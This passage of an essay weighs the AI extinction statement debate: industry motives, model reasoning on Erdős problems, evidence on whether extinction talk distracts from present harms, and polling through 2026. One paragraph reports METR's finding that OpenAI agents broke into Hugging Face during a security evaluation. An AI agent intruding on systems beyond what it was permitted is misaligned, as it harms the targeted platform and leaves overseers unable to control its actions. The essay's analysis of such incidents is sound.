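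Holding back a finished model is more than theatre, because a careful company would do the same with any defective product. A model that deceives its users is defective whether or not it could ever threaten humanity. OpenAI also did not stop developing AI. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Anthropic and Google have kept releasing more capable models too.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in words, proposing that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. An agreement would address the main weakness in Whittaker's comparison to a president, which is that no executive can switch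 off a rival's systems. The proposal is also another call for collective action, although Altman and Brockman could set a limit for their own company today.

Anthropic said in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work. A critic writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute saw such announcements as only a way to manufacture public trust. This reading is flawed because no announcement could count against it. Whittaker's test is fairer because a company could pass it, though none has so far.

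An executive who warns of extinction but keeps building AI isn't necessarily lying. They may sincerely fear it and believe that a less careful competitor would build the technology first if they stopped. That belief is convenient for the head of an AI company, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is sincere. This is a good reason to judge the companies by the rules they accept and the products they hold back, and to get estimates of the risk from people who don't work for them.

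### What language models can do

Motive matters less if the danger is real. Bender thought it wasn't, mainly because of what she believed language models could not do. She and Hanna wrote in Scientific American that large language models had no understanding of the text they produced, "let alone the ability to reason". They also objected that, without seeing a model's training data, outsiders could not check whether its answers were new.

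Open problems in mathematics largely avoid that difficulty. Barring the occasional forgotten paper, there is no published solution for the model to copy, and mathematicians can check a proof without knowing what the model learned from. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's announcement on 20 May 2026 that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős thought that, for points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, and the model showed that he was wrong.

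Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports another case from the same few weeks. Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem about a generalisation of prime numbers, and the model produced a solution.

Bender has not been persuaded. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, a 2026 opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, she and Gebru argue that the year's mathematical results were less novel than they looked. Marcus, a more technical sceptic, gives the models more credit. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, he suggests that the May announcement may have been partly marketing and rejects the idea that models are "smarter" than mathematicians. But he also says the real news was that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a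 model works through intermediate steps before answering, produced the result without the elaborate supporting software most earlier tools needed.

A proof that reuses known methods is still a proof. The 2023 claim that these systems could not reason is now false in the ordinary sense of reasoning, which is working out a correct answer to a new problem. Bender can still say that the models understand nothing, if understanding requires meaning or experience that a text-trained program lacks, and mathematical results don't settle that question.

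The argument for extinction risk doesn't need to settle it either. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne worry in *AI Safety* that an AI with superhuman capacities could use them to achieve any kind of goal, and that some goals might require destroying humanity, whether through misuse or because the system's goals differ from its makers'. A "goal" here can be any result the system's behaviour reliably brings about. Brauner and Chan's hospital algorithm competently pursued the wrong target without any feelings about Black patients, and more capable software can overcome more obstacles in pursuing a wrong target. Whittaker's jokes about ghost stories and Bender's about Skynet work against the idea of a machine waking up angry, but they don't address this argument. Its supporters still have to show that a misdirected system would become powerful enough, and hard enough to stop, to kill everyone, and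 a proof about points on a plane doesn't show that.

Evidence about misdirected systems is no longer only theoretical. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, reported that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation the month before. Gebru and Bender argue that the year's hacking incidents showed poor security, and that talk of a "runaway model" shifts blame from the company to its product. They are right that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do. But a company can be responsible for an action it never asked for, and poor security is one of the conditions under which a capable, misdirected system does the most damage. The incident also does not fit easily with Bender's description, three months earlier, of agents as text generators taking "random actions", because random actions seldom result in a break-in.

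## Evidence on distraction and messaging

A warning about extinction could be correct and still do some harm to people already hurt by AI systems. Readers might worry less about surveillance after hearing that AI could kill everyone. Newspapers might cover superintelligence instead of wrongful arrests, and foundations and legislators might shift money and time the same way. The distraction claim combines these effects, but the evidence on them differs a great deal. Researchers have run large experiments on readers. For the press, funders and governments, the evidence consists mostly of comparisons between the periods before and after the spring of 2023.

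### What headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting any data.

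Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms to society, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

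The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing present harms, and more likely to cause them, than existential ones.

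In one contrary result, from the second study, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The third study, with 4,800 participants, did not replicate this drop. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

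This result bears most directly on the critics' complaint, which is that present harms come to seem less important, not that people stop believing in them. The failed replication makes the result much less convincing but doesn't quite rule it out, because the two studies differed. In the second study, half the participants were British, and every participant rated one statement of each kind. The third study used only Americans and had them rate every statement. Hoes and Gilardi write in the text that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a safer conclusion than the one in their title.

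The experiments measured how five headlines affected people who had already lived through a year of news about AI and extinction, so they can't show the effect of that year's coverage. They also show little about institutions. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a foundation has a fixed budget. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, interpret the experiments similarly. They think the results count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. They also cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. That could happen without any change in public opinion, since voters don't choose what a summit discusses.

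### Searches and grants

Much of the evidence about effects beyond individual readers comes from one analysis written in late 2023. Its author worked in AI governance and stated that they were closer to the safety camp than to the ethics camp.

The author used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk from AI affected interest in the critics and the subjects they raise. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing) in searches for existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.4 standard deviations in searches for Bender. The estimate for Whittaker was 0.1, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Searches for copyright and "AI ethics" appeared to fall, with estimates of −0.3 and −0.1, and both margins of error excluded zero.

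The copyright figure is some evidence for the distraction claim, since Whittaker had named copyright as a subject the signatories would rather avoid. But searches for copyright rose after existential risk became big news, and the loss is only the model's estimate of how much more they would have risen otherwise. People also look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

The model is weak. It allows for general interest in AI but assumes that nothing else moves searches for existential risk and searches for the other subject together, which the author conceded was not true. For example, an article quoting Bender on the extinction statement could lead readers to look up both, but this would be little evidence of whether they went on to read about underpaid data labellers. Searches also measure readers' curiosity, which is only a rough guide to what newspapers print.

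Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the UK's AI summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press was reporting on suicides linked to chatbots. If searches reflect public interest, a present harm raised interest in regulation more than the warnings about extinction had.

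Grants to organisations that work on present harms grew in 2023. That August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how long.

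This evidence makes a sudden collapse in funding implausible, but it can't rule out a slower effect, because foundations take months to decide on a grant and longer to change their priorities. It also doesn't show how the total was divided. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a complaint from the ethics side that safety groups recruit more students, place more sympathisers in influential jobs and do more to shape how governments respond. Some people on the safety side deny this imbalance. Larger grants don't settle the dispute, because a charity's income can double while its share of the money falls.

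### Laws and summits

President Biden's executive order on AI, announced at the end of October 2023, was the first major American policy on the subject after the extinction statement. It covered bias, fraud, deception, privacy and lost jobs, which are present harms it should have neglected if fear of extinction had dominated the government's thinking. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had complained that month that talk of hypothetical existential harms diverts money and legislators' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills in 2023 on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference, though introducing a bill requires little commitment.

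The UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said they did not mean to play down misinformation, discrimination or automation, but thought national governments and existing international processes could handle these better. This division of labour is sensible in principle, but it answers the critics only if those other bodies do the work, and they rarely get the attention from ministers and the press that a summit does.

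### Testing the argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to state the distraction argument precisely and check it piece by piece. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
3. It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future.
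4. It leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet.

Another premise is that if these four things happen, people pay less attention to present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

They think ChatGPT explains the nearly eightfold growth in generative AI investment between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, better than fear does. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, as tobacco and energy executives were, but the latter usually played risks down. They also point out that California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content in 2024. He vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked smaller and more specialised models. They conclude that the distraction argument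 is "largely unsupported".

That is a fair verdict on the argument as they state it, but a critic can make a weaker claim, that talk of extinction gave executives who were already powerful something convenient to say. Swoboda and colleagues accept that companies could distract people if they spoke only about future systems and played down current harms. They also accept that some choices involve a real trade-off, since cleaning bias out of training data, for instance, might do nothing about existential risk. Their evidence on searches and funding comes from the late-2023 analysis, so it doesn't add independent support. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

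When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, Narayanan, a well-known sceptic who in 2023 had co-written the case against treating extinction as an urgent priority, said that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, for reasons that went beyond public opinion. He thought that the safety and ethics coalitions, though generally unwilling to work together, had often benefited from each other since Biden's order. Bristow and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the two groups support many of the same rules.

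The distraction claim therefore looks wrong about readers. It remains unproven about institutions, because nobody can observe how legislators would have spent 2023 if CAIS had published nothing. The UK summit is the clearest case in favour of the claim about institutions.

### What the public made of the sentence

Most Americans agreed with the extinction statement when pollsters showed it to them. Rethink Priorities, a non-profit think tank, polled 2,407 adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the statement appeared, and estimated from answers weighted to the population that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reported 70% agreement among 1,001 voters that July. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, though the polling company YouGov did the fieldwork. In the same poll, 82% did not trust technology executives to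 regulate AI, so many people evidently accepted the warning while sharing Whittaker's distrust of some of its signatories.

Public agreement with the statement came with little everyday worry. Rethink Priorities estimated that 68% of adults worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" at most, compared with 71% in April. Hinton's resignation, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement all fell between the two polls, so their combined effect on everyday worry was probably small. People's estimates of the risk depended heavily on how the question was asked. When asked for a percentage, half the public put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15% or more, although the most common answer was about 1%. In an earlier survey that offered words instead of numbers, 66% had called extinction "not at all likely".

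Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that, of the 342 people who disagreed, 36% thought other problems mattered more, often citing climate change, 23.4% didn't believe that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought it was not a threat yet, with some giving more than one reason. Younger people were much more likely than older ones to put other problems first. Many objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, including one who wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". CAIS had presumably chosen those examples to show how serious it thought the danger was, but these readers compared AI with them and judged it less serious.

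Rethink Priorities did not list the AI industry's motives among its themes. The critics' main suspicion was apparently not what put ordinary people off, at least when they were judging a sentence that names nobody. News stories did name people, and many named executives first. The executives' names probably brought the statement much of its coverage and much of the suspicion, but this is an inference from the press reports. Measuring this would require showing some people the sentence with the executives' names and others the sentence without them, which Rethink Priorities did not do.

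The statement's brevity won signatures, but it left readers to guess at the executives' motives, the remedies they wanted and their concern for present harms. Whittaker and Bender gave unflattering answers on all three, and reporters published them. The 22-word sentence is also easy to quote without its preface. Mentioning present harms in the sentence itself might have weakened the claim that it was a distraction, but fewer people might have signed it.

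### Jobs, children and extinction

By 2025 some people who take the risk of extinction seriously had begun to doubt that they should campaign on it. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State, want public pressure for rules that would reduce both catastrophic risk and everyday harm. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

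The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. This method ranks messages against one another, and respondents cannot rate everything highly. Messages about jobs scored best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

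The test measured which messages people preferred and did not require them to act, for example by signing a petition or calling a politician. A message that ranks last of six may still have an effect. Three messages are also a small sample for any theme, and one unpopular message about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for mental health. Still, the finding is a little more credible because it is unwelcome to people who have spent years warning about extinction, and the group reporting it shares their concern.

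Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that this happens because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers outside their own experience. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Their results fit the first explanation rather poorly, since messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also remind people of death, did better than messages about existential risk. People may find it easier to picture a bomb or a virus than a machine that escapes control.

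They advise campaigning on jobs and children, and turning the resulting pressure into safety tests, independent audits and legal liability that would also help against catastrophes. This might work, but they concede that such a campaign could achieve only something like age limits for chatbots. It could also damage trust, because people who care about present harms for their own sake may resent campaigners who take up those issues mainly because they poll well.

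The test is also relevant to Whittaker's complaint that a frightening story was hijacking attention. If extinction is the least compelling of six themes, it is unlikely to be distracting the public from the other five. Ministers and legislators could be more susceptible to the extinction message, but nobody tested the messages on them.

### Polls in 2026

Americans have since become warier of AI in general. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view, while 2% said AI was advancing too slowly. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs, and that a growing number thought it was doing more harm than good in their daily lives. In October, Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is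 developing too fast* (2026) reported an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% called the pace too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow.

In the October poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. AP-NORC's summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), leads with these two findings. Most people also wanted the government to limit environmental harm. The public doesn't seem to treat these as rival causes, which is roughly what Hendrycks hoped for with his "yes/and". But respondents could call every goal important without having to choose between them, and keeping AI under human control is a broader and milder aim than preventing extinction.

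Specific remedies are popular too. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute was looking for such support, and an off switch is hard to oppose when the question doesn't mention any downsides.

None of these polls shows that the extinction statement changed anyone's mind. The 2026 figures came three years after the statement, and any of the new products, layoffs, lawsuits and hacking incidents in between could have influenced opinion more.

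The statement asked people to make preventing extinction a priority, but it has had little success with voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely and still ranked two other issues above AI. Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion could then shift fast. He compares it to abortion, where polls gave little hint of how strongly Americans would react until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade.
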